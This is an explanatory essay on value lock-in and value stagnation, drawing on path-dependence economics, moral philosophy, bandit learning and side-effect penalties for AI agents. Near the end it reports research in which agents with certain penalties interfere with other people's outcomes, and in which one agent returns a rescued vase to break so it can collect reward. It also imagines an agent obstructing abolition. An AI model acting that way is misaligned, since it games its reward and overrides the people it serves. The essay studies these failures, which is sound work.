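# Value lock-in and stagnation from AI systems optimised for stability

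## What are value lock-in and value stagnation?

Value lock-in is an event after which one value system, or a narrow set of them, is very likely to guide powerful actors for an extremely long time. Value stagnation is a condition in which values change more slowly than they otherwise would, or stop changing, permanently or temporarily. Both ideas are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train some AI systems to act cautiously or follow preferences people expressed in the past, and because a government could in principle use AI to hold itself to a fixed purpose.

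The standard railway gauge is a small, well-documented example of an arrangement that has outlasted the reasons for it. The rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's railway routes. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces this gauge to horse-drawn tramways at a group of coal mines near Newcastle in England. George Stephenson, an engineer who had worked with those tramways, kept the gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, and builders elsewhere copied it. Trains now run on it at 300 kilometres an hour. None of the original equipment is still in use, and engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge. The gauge survives because new trains and track must be compatible with existing ones, and because a line that changes gauge loses its connection to neighbouring lines. Spain, whose gauge differs from that of France,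 has put off a conversion estimated to cost $5 billion.

### From path dependence to lock-in

Economists call this path dependence, meaning that where a process ends up depends on early events that could have gone differently. Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool contract proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, and if they had won, most of the world's trains might run on that gauge.

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how lock-in happens in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first some drivers use each side, but once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else adopts it, and small incentives to individual drivers will not get them to switch.

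Arthur's formal model describes the same process among buyers who arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, and each technology gains value as more people adopt it. In Puffert's numerical version, a buyer values the favoured technology at 10 and the other at 8, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value. The buyer's leaning is therefore worth 2 points, or twenty adoptions. When A leads B by more than twenty, even people who lean towards B choose A, and from then on the lead only grows. Until then the lead changes at random, so the order of arrival decides the winner, which need not be the better technology. If adoption instead makes a technology less valuable, as when builders of hydroelectric plants run out of good dam sites, the process corrects itself and the market settles into a predictable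 split.

Political scientists adopted the idea, often loosely. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) distinguishes a broad usage, in which earlier events affect later ones, from a narrow one, in which each step down a path makes it harder to leave. The narrow usage describes entrenchment, the process by which an arrangement becomes harder to change. Pierson uses an urn model from probability theory to show why timing matters so much. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls settles in every trial, but at a level that differs between trials and depends mostly on the first few draws.

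Institutions become entrenched for much the same reasons as technologies. They take a lot to set up, people learn to work with them, they are more useful when others follow them too, and people back the arrangement they expect to last. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economist Douglass North (1993) observes that if a society's rules reward piracy, piratical organisations will form. Those organisations then have reason to defend the rules. Pierson argues that politics is even more prone to this than the economy, because office-holders can use their authority to gain more power, voters struggle to tell which policy caused which result, and the designers of political institutions usually make them deliberately hard to change.

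Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubt that bad outcomes of this kind last. They argue that people look ahead, and that the owner of a better technology can sell it below cost until it catches on. Their best-known target is the QWERTY keyboard, long the textbook example of an inferior standard that stuck. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies they cite found an advantage of two to six per cent at most for the rival Dvorak layout, and agrees with them that switching would cost more than it gained. Britain's small coal wagons are a harder case for them. By one estimate, modern wagons under the railways' own control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent, but the small ones stayed in service until the state nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War, because ownership was scattered and regulation protected the owners.

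Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about what others will choose can also strengthen the tendency to lock in. The remedy Liebowitz and Margolis propose depends on somebody owning the better option, but Pierson points out that nobody can patent an economic institution and collect the long-term gains. A moral outlook has no owner either, so there is little reason to expect markets to move a society away from a poor one.

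Stagnation concerns how fast values change. North describes the roughly five centuries between the fall of Rome and western Europe's recovery as a period of apparent economic stagnation. That period ended, and a value system can likewise stand still for centuries and then change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents a model of a population whose AI assistants pull people towards the values they used to hold. When institutions in the model follow public opinion, people and institutions slow each other down. The researchers call this effect "double stagnation", compare it with the findings of Arthur and North, and present it as a compounding of value lock-in. But as long as the assistants keep learning from their users at all, the steady pace of change in the model's equations falls without reaching zero, so this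 result is about stagnation rather than lock-in.

Lock-in is the extreme end of the scale. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats it as a stricter form of path dependency, in which a past choice makes the alternatives practically unattainable. The economic cases are much better evidence for this mechanism than for the time spans philosophers have in mind. Stephenson's gauge has been a railway standard for about two centuries, while the coal wagons went out of use soon after their ownership changed.

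### Competing definitions

The best-known definition of value lock-in comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He defines it as an event that causes one value system, or a set of them, to "persist for an extremely long time". Reason's review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, quotes this definition and lists MacAskill's examples, which include a world government, a dominant AI that executes a fixed set of rules, and early settlement of space under norms that the first settlers choose.

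Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023) instead defines lock-in in terms of uncertainty. On this definition, a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards because far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot predict such things as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born.

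If five constitutions each had a one in five chance of governing the world in the distant future, and a war raised one constitution's chance to 98 per cent, the war would be a lock-in event even if that constitution had not yet come into force. MacAskill's wording fits this case less well, because it requires something that already exists to persist.

The general definition is broad enough to include human extinction, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add a narrower idea, global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. This can happen even if people without power dissent. To count as global value lock-in, the condition must last for at least millions of years and substantially affect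 how good the long-run future is.

They also reject an earlier definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", because it is hard to judge who is able to change what when the entities in charge were designed to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a leader who rashly locks in a first guess from a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument, but is unlikely to change its mind.

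MacAskill has come to find the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state with no exit. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that in some of the central cases those in power could revise their views and reshape society but never do. For example, a government might keep every legal means of amending its constitution and leave them unused for a million years. Such a society is arguably free to change under Ord's formula, but it is locked in under a definition based on probability.

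MacAskill also finds it inadequate to define lock-in as any state that persists. A loose standard would include cases that nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one would exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. He considers the definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman the best available, but notes that its terms "notable" uncertainty and "significant" reduction are vague, so it makes lock-in a large amount of predictable path dependence with no sharp threshold. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which covers effects that could easily have failed to occur, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably alter how good the future is likely to be.

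Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that an institution could add to its stability gradually, first for decades and then for centuries, so that nobody could name the year lock-in happened.

### Values, beliefs, institutions and power

Values, factual beliefs, institutions and the holders of power can all persist, but not necessarily together. Values sometimes outlive the institutions that shaped them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites a finding by Nunn and Wantchekon that descendants of populations heavily exposed to the African slave trades still trust other people less, long after the trades ended.

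Factual beliefs can persist for reasons that have little to do with morality. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that when AI speeds up research within existing scientific frameworks, it also makes those frameworks harder to abandon, because they become more productive. Testing this argument about incentives would require comparing how often fields with and without such tools change their basic assumptions.

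North defines institutions as the constraints people devise to structure their dealings with one another: formal rules, informal norms and the means of enforcing them. Institutions are external to people's minds, unlike beliefs, but each shapes the other. This is why North describes "stuck" societies as having both belief systems and institutions that fail to solve new problems. Changing one may have no effect if the other stays the same.

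Whether values persist is a separate question from who holds power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an argument by the economist Bryan Caplan that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. In both countries, doctrine shifted from leader to leader while the same party ruled. Values can also outlast changes of power. MacAskill points out that the liberal values in the United States Constitution have lasted, in modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years, through many changes of government. He thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the persistence of any individual or regime. On that view, a permanent ruling party whose aims kept evolving would be less of a concern than a succession of parties that all served the same fixed values.

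### AI systems optimised for stability

Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals or values that its designers or users intend. Much alignment work concerns language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers commonly refine these models by training them on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. Tomašev and colleagues call training on human feedback arguably the most common approach to alignment.

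The phrase "optimised for stability" can describe three kinds of system. They work differently, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Some systems avoid options with uncertain results, or are penalised for changing their environment. A cleaning robot might lose points for each object it moves unnecessarily, measured against a baseline such as the state of the room when it started. This preference for existing conditions comes from the decision rule, so the robot would have it even with no information about human values. Researchers can measure the strength of the preference by analysing the rule mathematically and running trials in simulated environments.

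Other systems follow a record of past values. An assistant may rely on what it learned about its user from old conversations, and a language model reflects the judgements of the people who rated its answers at some earlier date. If the record goes out of date, the system may draw people back towards those older values. Developers can also carry a record forward from one model to the next. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave durable traces in later models. Evidence about these systems has to come from people as well as machines, and should cover whether users' views shift after long contact with a system and how often developers update what it has learned.

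An institution can also use AI to hold itself to fixed goals. The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make very long-lasting institutions technically feasible. MacAskill's example is a dominant state that gives an AGI the task of enforcing its constitution. Such a system need not be cautious or learn from its users. It could take large risks and transform the economy while the goal stayed the same. Here someone intends the permanence, whereas the robot and the assistant would produce it as a by-product. The relevant evidence is whether AI systems keep their goals as they learn, and whether anyone with enough power would want to build such an institution and could defend it against rivals.

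## What would be lost if present values were frozen?

If an institution, or the combined effect of many cautious AI systems, kept today's values in place for centuries, whether that would be a loss depends on how good those values are. The main argument that it would be a loss is that past societies were confidently wrong about grave matters, and nothing clearly sets the present apart from them. Present values therefore probably contain serious errors too, and a freeze would preserve those errors along with everything worth keeping.

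Immanuel Kant, one of the most influential modern philosophers, was an early advocate of international cooperation. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, he also thought that women had no place in civil society and that it was acceptable to kill illegitimate children. A society that had permanently adopted Kant's values would have kept all of these views.

### Two arguments from moral error

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that Western societies are probably committing some great wrong without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), large in scale, and the responsibility of many people. By this standard, American slavery was a moral catastrophe, and people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced shared responsibility for it.

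Williams's first argument is inductive. Nearly every known society has oppressed people for their race, sex or religion, fought unnecessary wars, or routinely tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible thought they were doing right. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had given up human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Some generation may get everything right, but Williams thinks its parents would probably have got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, which suggests that his generation is not the one.

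Williams admits that he is not a historian and that his claim about sincerity is largely an impression. A more serious objection is that he judges the past by present values and then concludes that present values are unreliable. This objection is weaker than it seems, because if two societies confidently disagree about whether slavery is permissible, at least one is wrong, so confidence is a poor guide to being right. Errors may have become fewer over time, but a single remaining error on the scale of slavery would be enough to support his conclusion.

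The second argument, which Williams calls disjunctive, does not rely on history. A society can be wrong about who has moral standing, what harms them, how severely to punish, how much to help foreigners, or what it owes to future generations. On most of these questions it can be wrong in either direction. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has permitted about a million killings a year. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrong of killing is proportional to consciousness, killing a hundred million of them a year is a comparable wrong.

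Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that current practice is not catastrophic. The chance that it is not catastrophic on any of them is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent, so at least one catastrophe is more likely than not.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. At 99 per cent confidence per question, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 54 to 14 per cent. Williams points out that some of the possible errors exclude each other, which raises the chance of at least one. Courts, for example, cannot punish the same offenders both too harshly and too leniently. But errors may also share a cause, such as a mistaken view of whose suffering counts, and if all 15 answers were right or wrong together, the chance of a catastrophe would be only 5 per cent. Williams thinks the real list is much longer than 15 and that many items deserve more than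 5 per cent. The argument is a reason to think serious error is likely, but the 54 per cent figure deserves little weight.

Williams concludes that societies should treat intellectual progress and flexibility as urgent. He rejects the opposite strategy, in which people minimise their impact on the world and avoid anything with long-term effects, because their children "would be as ignorant as we are". His example of what not to do is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to keep the southern states from seceding. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have lost the power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have restored that power.

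These arguments show at most that present values contain errors. Freezing those values would be a loss only if later changes would correct more than they spoil.

### Was the end of slavery bound to happen?

The abolition of slavery is the standard example of a moral correction, so it matters whether abolition was inevitable. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that it was contingent, meaning history could easily have gone otherwise.

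MacAskill disputes the older view, which goes back to the historian Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. At the time of abolition, Britain's colonies grew more sugar than the rest of the world combined. To secure the 1833 act, the government paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual spending. Between 1807 and 1867, the campaign against other countries' slave trading cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of national income a year. Mechanisation might eventually have reduced the number of slaves, but machines came late to sugar and cotton harvesting, and many enslaved people worked as servants or in skilled trades.

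Even if moral change caused abolition, abolition may not have been an accident. The historian David Eltis argues that once north-western Europeans accepted equal rights, they moved towards ending slavery in order to be consistent. MacAskill replies that people can live with inconsistency for a very long time. Slavery in China declined and returned over many centuries before it was finally abolished in 1909, and Saudi Arabia and Yemen kept slavery legal until 1962. The evidence cannot settle whether abolition was an accident, because it spread across the world in a single wave and there is no independent case to compare it with.

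Christopher Leslie Brown, the historian MacAskill relies on most, has stated his view more strongly in some places than in others. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, he called the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely", and added that nobody can prove or disprove such a claim. But in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, he says he is not calling abolition unlikely or highly contingent, only denying that modernisation would have produced it by itself. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. The weaker claim has wide support. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, finds that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. He adds that Brown stresses the unusual moment after Britain lost its American colonies, while MacAskill stresses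 activists' choices.

Critics on the left object to what MacAskill leaves out. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* accuses him of separating morality from the history of capitalism. It also points out that he cites Robin Blackburn against Eric Williams, although Blackburn considers his own findings consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that he gives little attention to slave revolts and the Haitian revolution, and perhaps none to the American Civil War. These are fair complaints about the causes of abolition, but they do not make abolition look inevitable, because the outcomes of wars and revolts are at least as uncertain as those of a petition campaign.

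Brown's research also complicates the idea that past societies were morally blind. By the 1780s many Britons already thought slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. Brown compares them to people today who eat meat while knowing that it involves cruelty. This changed when opposing slavery became politically useful and a way to display virtue. The values an AI system learns from records would therefore depend heavily on the source. Records of what Britons of that time bought and tolerated would support slavery, while records of what troubled them would not.

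If Brown and MacAskill are right that abolition was contingent, freezing values in 1780 would have preserved slavery, but leaving them open did not guarantee its end. Contingency raises the value of the political conditions that let a small movement succeed. It also makes present gains look lucky, which is a reason to protect them.

### Scepticism about moral progress

In *The Perils of Believing in Progress* (2026), the political theorist Jacob Levy argues against the popular idea that history bends towards justice. In his view, injustice and unfreedom are permanent features of political life, and people who imagine them away tend to describe them in language that makes them seem legitimate. *Why Moral Progress Is Not Inevitable*, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes an earlier essay in which Levy points out that the Holocaust and the Atlantic slave trade were new evils that depended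 on new capabilities. The blog adds that communist and fascist governments revived forced labour on a huge scale within decades of abolition. By MacAskill's figures, Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War.

Levy denies that the passage of time reveals what is right or wrong, but he does not deny that some things are right and others wrong. His view removes one objection to freezing values, that a freeze would interrupt an improvement already under way, but it does not support a freeze. If injustice is permanent, a final settlement would contain some of it, and the people in charge would have a strong incentive to call the result just.

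In *An illusion with a future*, the philosopher John Gray argues that scientific knowledge accumulates, but each generation has to relearn the skills of ethics and politics and can easily lose them. He sees gains such as the prohibition of torture as real but insecure. On its own, this would support entrenching good rules while they exist. But Gray also thinks that basic values conflict permanently, as justice does with mercy and personal autonomy with social cohesion, so any fixed ranking of them would sacrifice something people need.

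People often tell Levy that his view is demoralising, because nobody will work for justice without believing in progress. In the second part of the lecture, *What Progress Narratives Gain Us, and What They Cost* (2026), he traces this thought to Kant, who saw belief in moral progress as a precondition of moral action, not an established fact. Levy prefers Augustine as a guide, but he points to an argument of Kant's that doesn't depend on expecting progress. Kant held that armies must not massacre civilians or send assassins, because such acts make a later peace impossible. One can similarly defend keeping values open to revision as a duty not to close off a better future, even without a strong reason to expect one.

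### What "loss" means without moral truth

Evan Williams assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He concedes that someone who denies realism can reject both of his arguments, because a whole society cannot be mistaken about moral facts if there are none.

The usual way to explain why a freeze would be a loss is to compare people's present values with those they would endorse on reflection, if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned consistently and listened to those affected. This works well for eighteenth-century Britain, where many people were already uneasy about slavery. A freeze would have kept them from living up to a standard they partly held, and we can call that a loss without appealing to any moral truth beyond their own views.

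Judging what would be lost by what people would value after careful reflection works less well in harder cases. A sincere Nazi who reflected carefully might become a more consistent Nazi, and people who start from different values may end in different places. Deciding what counts as good reflection, and who has to be heard, is itself a value judgement. If the standard excludes animals, a permanent freeze that harms them will not count as a loss.

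Whether freezing values causes a loss also depends on whose judgment counts. In *Will MacAskill*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, MacAskill says that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people would now be praising the result as moral progress. If the standard is what people living under a frozen system endorse, a sufficiently thorough freeze causes no loss, because it also shapes what they endorse. Using what people endorse now would make every departure from present values a loss, so freezing them would look prudent. Judging by what present people would endorse after reflection avoids both results, but only if reflection could change their minds, in which case they have a reason not to fix their values before reflecting.

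### The case for stability

Some values seem worth making hard to change. Bans on weapons of mass destruction are the clearest case, because one lapse could be irreversible. As an illustration, a ban with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. At 99.9 per cent a year, the figure would be about 90 per cent. A ban that each new government is free to reconsider may therefore not be enough.

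Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2024) give a general reason for this kind of caution in *On the prospects of longtermism*. MacAskill is hopeful about the future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this but reply that harm is much easier to do. Anyone with a car could kill a crowd today, but almost nobody could save as many people. Technology has produced weapons that could kill billions and nothing that could do comparable good. People can therefore cause great harm by mistake, or as a side effect of pursuing smaller benefits for themselves and those close to them. If they are right, unguided change is more dangerous than people's motives suggest.

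Rights and democratic procedures are another candidate for entrenchment. In an interview with Phoebe Maltz Bovy, *The Cult of Now* (2021), Levy says liberal democracies that had looked fairly entrenched before the 2008 financial crisis had come to look much less so, and that Hungary and Turkey were falling out of the category altogether. Values that protect criticism and peaceful changes of government make it easier to correct other values, so entrenching them differs from entrenching a particular policy. Williams's objection to Prohibition illustrates the difference. The Eighteenth Amendment could have given Congress the power to restrict alcohol, but it banned alcohol outright and so bound later legislators who would know far more about the effects. Williams recommends sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless people who have lived with it choose to renew it.

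Even a good entrenched rule can contain an error. The Thirteenth Amendment banned slavery in the United States except as punishment for crime, and because the Constitution is hard to amend, both the ban and the exception are hard to remove. MacAskill notes that because of the exception, thousands of American prisoners still legally work for about a dollar an hour, and some for nothing.

Persson and Savulescu agree with MacAskill that values can lock in, but doubt that the ones he favours will. They think this would require longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, to become a leading ideal worldwide. They consider that very unlikely while people care mostly about themselves, those close to them and the near future, and they call for moral enhancement, including by biological means, to weaken this partiality. They also doubt that tolerance is safe.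 MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which some institutions and ideas must be locked in to prevent a more complete lock-in. Persson and Savulescu reply that a tolerant society gives intolerant movements room to grow and win.

Persson and Savulescu's argument about longtermism applies to lock-in by general agreement. It has less force if a small group with overwhelming power could impose its values, since no one else would need to share them. But such a group would probably be partial too. Their point is then a warning that the values most likely to be locked in are those that serve whoever can lock them in.

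### An illustrative calculation

A small example shows how these considerations combine. All its numbers are invented. Score the future under present values at 0, which is also the score of a permanent freeze. If values stay open and change for the better, the future gains 40 points. If they change for the worse, it loses 60, a larger figure because harm is easier to do and often permanent. Let p be the chance that change is for the better, and r the share of bad changes that people later notice and undo. Ignoring the harm done before people undo a bad change, openness is worth:

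40p − 60(1 − p)(1 − r)

| Chance that change is for the better (p) | Value of openness if people undo no bad changes | If they undo half | If they undo all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −30 | −9 | +12 |
| 50% | −10 | +5 | +20 |
| 70% | +10 | +19 | +28 |

If people can't undo any bad changes, openness is better than a freeze only when p is above 60 per cent. If they can undo half of the bad changes, the threshold falls to about 43 per cent, and if they can undo all of them, openness is always better.

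It also matters whether people can lift the freeze. Suppose a pause loses 2 points but gives people time to study their values, which raises p from 50 to 70 per cent. Even if no later change can be undone, pausing and then opening up is worth 8 points, compared with −10 for openness from the start and 0 for a permanent freeze. The "long reflection", a proposed period of moral inquiry before any irreversible step, rests on similar reasoning. But if the pause also stops inquiry, as in the minimal-impact society Williams rejects, people learn nothing from it and still lose the 2 points.

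Nobody knows the true value of p. Patel put the pessimistic case to MacAskill that if present values are a lucky draw, further change may bring them back towards the average. MacAskill agreed that present values are probably better than a fresh draw would be, but denied that moral change is a random walk, because good arguments influence what people come to believe, though he called this a weak force. The table's figures depend on that influence in two ways, because it affects both how often values improve and how often people undo bad changes rather than good ones. If people undid good and bad changes equally often, every figure in the "no bad changes" column would shrink by the same proportion, and no negative figure would become positive.

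## Does a machine built to avoid uncertainty favour the way things are?

A machine that avoids uncertainty will usually favour existing arrangements, because more is known about them than about anything that might replace them.

### A known option and an unknown one

In one example, an agent (a program that picks actions to collect reward) repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives one point with a known chance of 0.5. Option B gives one point with a chance of 0.6, but the agent isn't given this number. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible chance for B as equally likely. After s successes and f failures with B, it estimates B's chance as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). In each round it picks the option with the higher chance, using its estimate for B, and it picks B in a tie.

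The agent initially estimates both options at 0.5, so it tries B. It stays with B until failures outnumber successes, when its estimate for B falls below 0.5 and it switches to A. The agent learns nothing about B while using A, so the estimate never recovers and the agent never returns to B, even though B is the better option.

Let h be the probability that the agent eventually gives up. The first try fails with probability 0.4, and the agent gives up at once. It succeeds with probability 0.6, and later failures must then outnumber later successes by two for the agent to give up, which has probability h². So h = 0.4 + 0.6h². The relevant solution is h = 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Agents that give up do so after only five tries on average.

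If the agent subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, the whole penalty falls on B, because A's chance is known. B's score then starts below 0.5, so the agent never tries B, even if B would pay out every time. A penalty of 0.001 is enough to cause this.

A bonus for uncertainty instead encourages exploration, which means trying options of uncertain value to learn about them. If the agent has tried B n times and adds b/(n + 2) to its estimate for B, it keeps trying B until failures outnumber successes by more than 2b. The chance of wrongly giving up on B is 2/3 raised to the power of the margin at which the agent quits. The last column of the table shows what the agent loses by persisting when B is actually worse than A and succeeds with a probability of only 0.4.

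| Treatment of uncertainty | Lead of failures at which the agent quits B | Chance of quitting if B pays 0.6 | Average points lost if B pays 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any penalty | Never tries B | 100% | 0 |
| None | 1 | 67% | 0.5 |
| Bonus with b = 0.5 | 2 | 44% | 1 |
| Bonus with b = 2 | 5 | 13% | 2.5 |
| Bonus with b = 4.5 | 10 | 2% | 5 |

Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that gives up early on a good B loses nearly 100 points. A bonus with b = 2 therefore saves more than 50 points on average if B is good, but loses two extra points if B is bad. The penalty does best only when B is bad, and then saves only half a point compared with ignoring uncertainty.

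### When learning stops for good

Economists encountered this problem when studying prices. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a monopolist who does not know how much customers will buy at each price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that this seller often faces the same problem as a gambler with two slot machines of unknown quality, hence the name "bandit problem". Each price corresponds to a machine, and the seller can learn about a price only by charging it.

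Rothschild's seller is more sophisticated than the agent above, because it plans ahead and experiments whenever the information is worth the cost. It can still settle permanently on the wrong price, an outcome known as incomplete learning. This happens because the seller discounts the future, so at some point another experiment costs more today than the seller expects to gain later. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that the result depends on this discounting, and cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that a closely related optimal rule learns completely without it. In the two-option example, discovering that B is better gains 0.1 points a round. That is worth 1 point in total to an agent that values each round at 90 per cent of the one before, and 10 points to an agent that values it at 99 per cent. An impatient agent can therefore be right, by its own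 standard, to stop experimenting.

A later paper, *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023), examines how common such failures are among agents that don't plan ahead. It models customers who arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products, and choose the one that looks better. Nobody tries a product for the benefit of later customers. All but a few customers can end up with the worse product, and the probability of this does not fall to zero as the number of customers grows. Moderate optimism about uncertain products lowers the probability but does not eliminate it. That takes extreme optimism that grows with the number of rounds, as in a standard algorithm called UCB1, where the bonus on a neglected option slowly rises until the agent tries it again. If even a small share of customers are optimists who lean towards the less certain product, their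 reviews lead most of the others to the better one.

In this model, pessimistic customers get stuck about as often as neutral ones, however pessimistic they are. In the two-option example, a tiny penalty raised the failure rate from two thirds to 100%. The effect is milder here because both products begin with some reviews, so the pessimism applies to both, whereas only B is uncertain in the two-option example. Caution does the most damage when one option has a long record and the other has none, as is usually the case with an established institution and a proposed reform.

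The comparison has limits, because people can often learn about a reform without adopting it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the failure to partial feedback, where the agent sees only the result of the option it chose. If it also saw the reward the other option would have given, it could succeed by always choosing the one that looked better. A country that can watch its neighbour try a reform is closer to that situation. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the exact condition under which an agent that never explores succeeds in the long run. Roughly, the agent must learn enough about the options it doesn't take from the ones it does. When the condition holds, almost any method succeeds. But *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) interprets this line of work as showing that, in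 ordinary bandit problems, an agent that never explores typically has some chance of failing permanently.

### Penalties for changing the world

A different kind of caution concerns side effects. A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to mention the vase. Around 2018, researchers began to look for a general penalty on disturbing the world that would spare designers from listing every possible accident. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this reward at each step:

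task reward − β × (distance from the baseline)

The baseline is the reference state of the world, and β sets how heavily departures from it count against the agent. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, since the detour loses it little reward, but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette.

Their measure of distance, called relative reachability, asks which situations the agent could still bring about. If R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, the distance between the current state x and the baseline x′ is the average over all states s of

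max(R(x′; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The agent incurs a small penalty for pushing a box sideways but a large one for pushing it into a corner, because it can't retrieve the box from there and many states become unreachable.

The choice of baseline matters more for this question. An obvious candidate is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer who will eat it at the end of the belt. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can do so in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, so it is penalised for a change it did not make. With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, the agent learned to take the sushi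 off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left the customer alone.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) found the same behaviour with another measure, attainable utility. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of them, up or down. In one test, a pallet was moving towards a person. The agent with a starting-state baseline acted to stop the pallet, although its task did not require this.

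Designers can instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent.

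The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent incurs a penalty for a change only once, when it makes it, and has no reason to undo it later. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase falling off a belt two steps after the agent puts it there, the method also simulates what would happen later if the agent acted and if it did nothing.

| Baseline | What the current world is compared with | Blocks other people's changes? | Undoes its own useful work? |
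|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Yes | No |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | No | In most versions |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | No | No |

If the state of the world includes laws and customs, the starting-state baseline is a simple formal model of entrenchment. An agent deployed in 1780 with this baseline and enough power would have had a reason to obstruct the abolition of slavery, because abolition would have moved the world away from its starting state. It would have had the same reason to obstruct the spread of slavery, since the penalty applies whether a change is good or bad.

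The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it changes as society does, but the agent is still reluctant to take part in change. It gets no penalty when people carry out a reform themselves, but it does if it helps them. It is also penalised for disrupting a trend, so the bias favours the present course of events more than the present state. Krakovna and colleagues show why that can be a poor standard with the example of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, so an agent that measures its effects against doing nothing gets no penalty for spilling the coffee.

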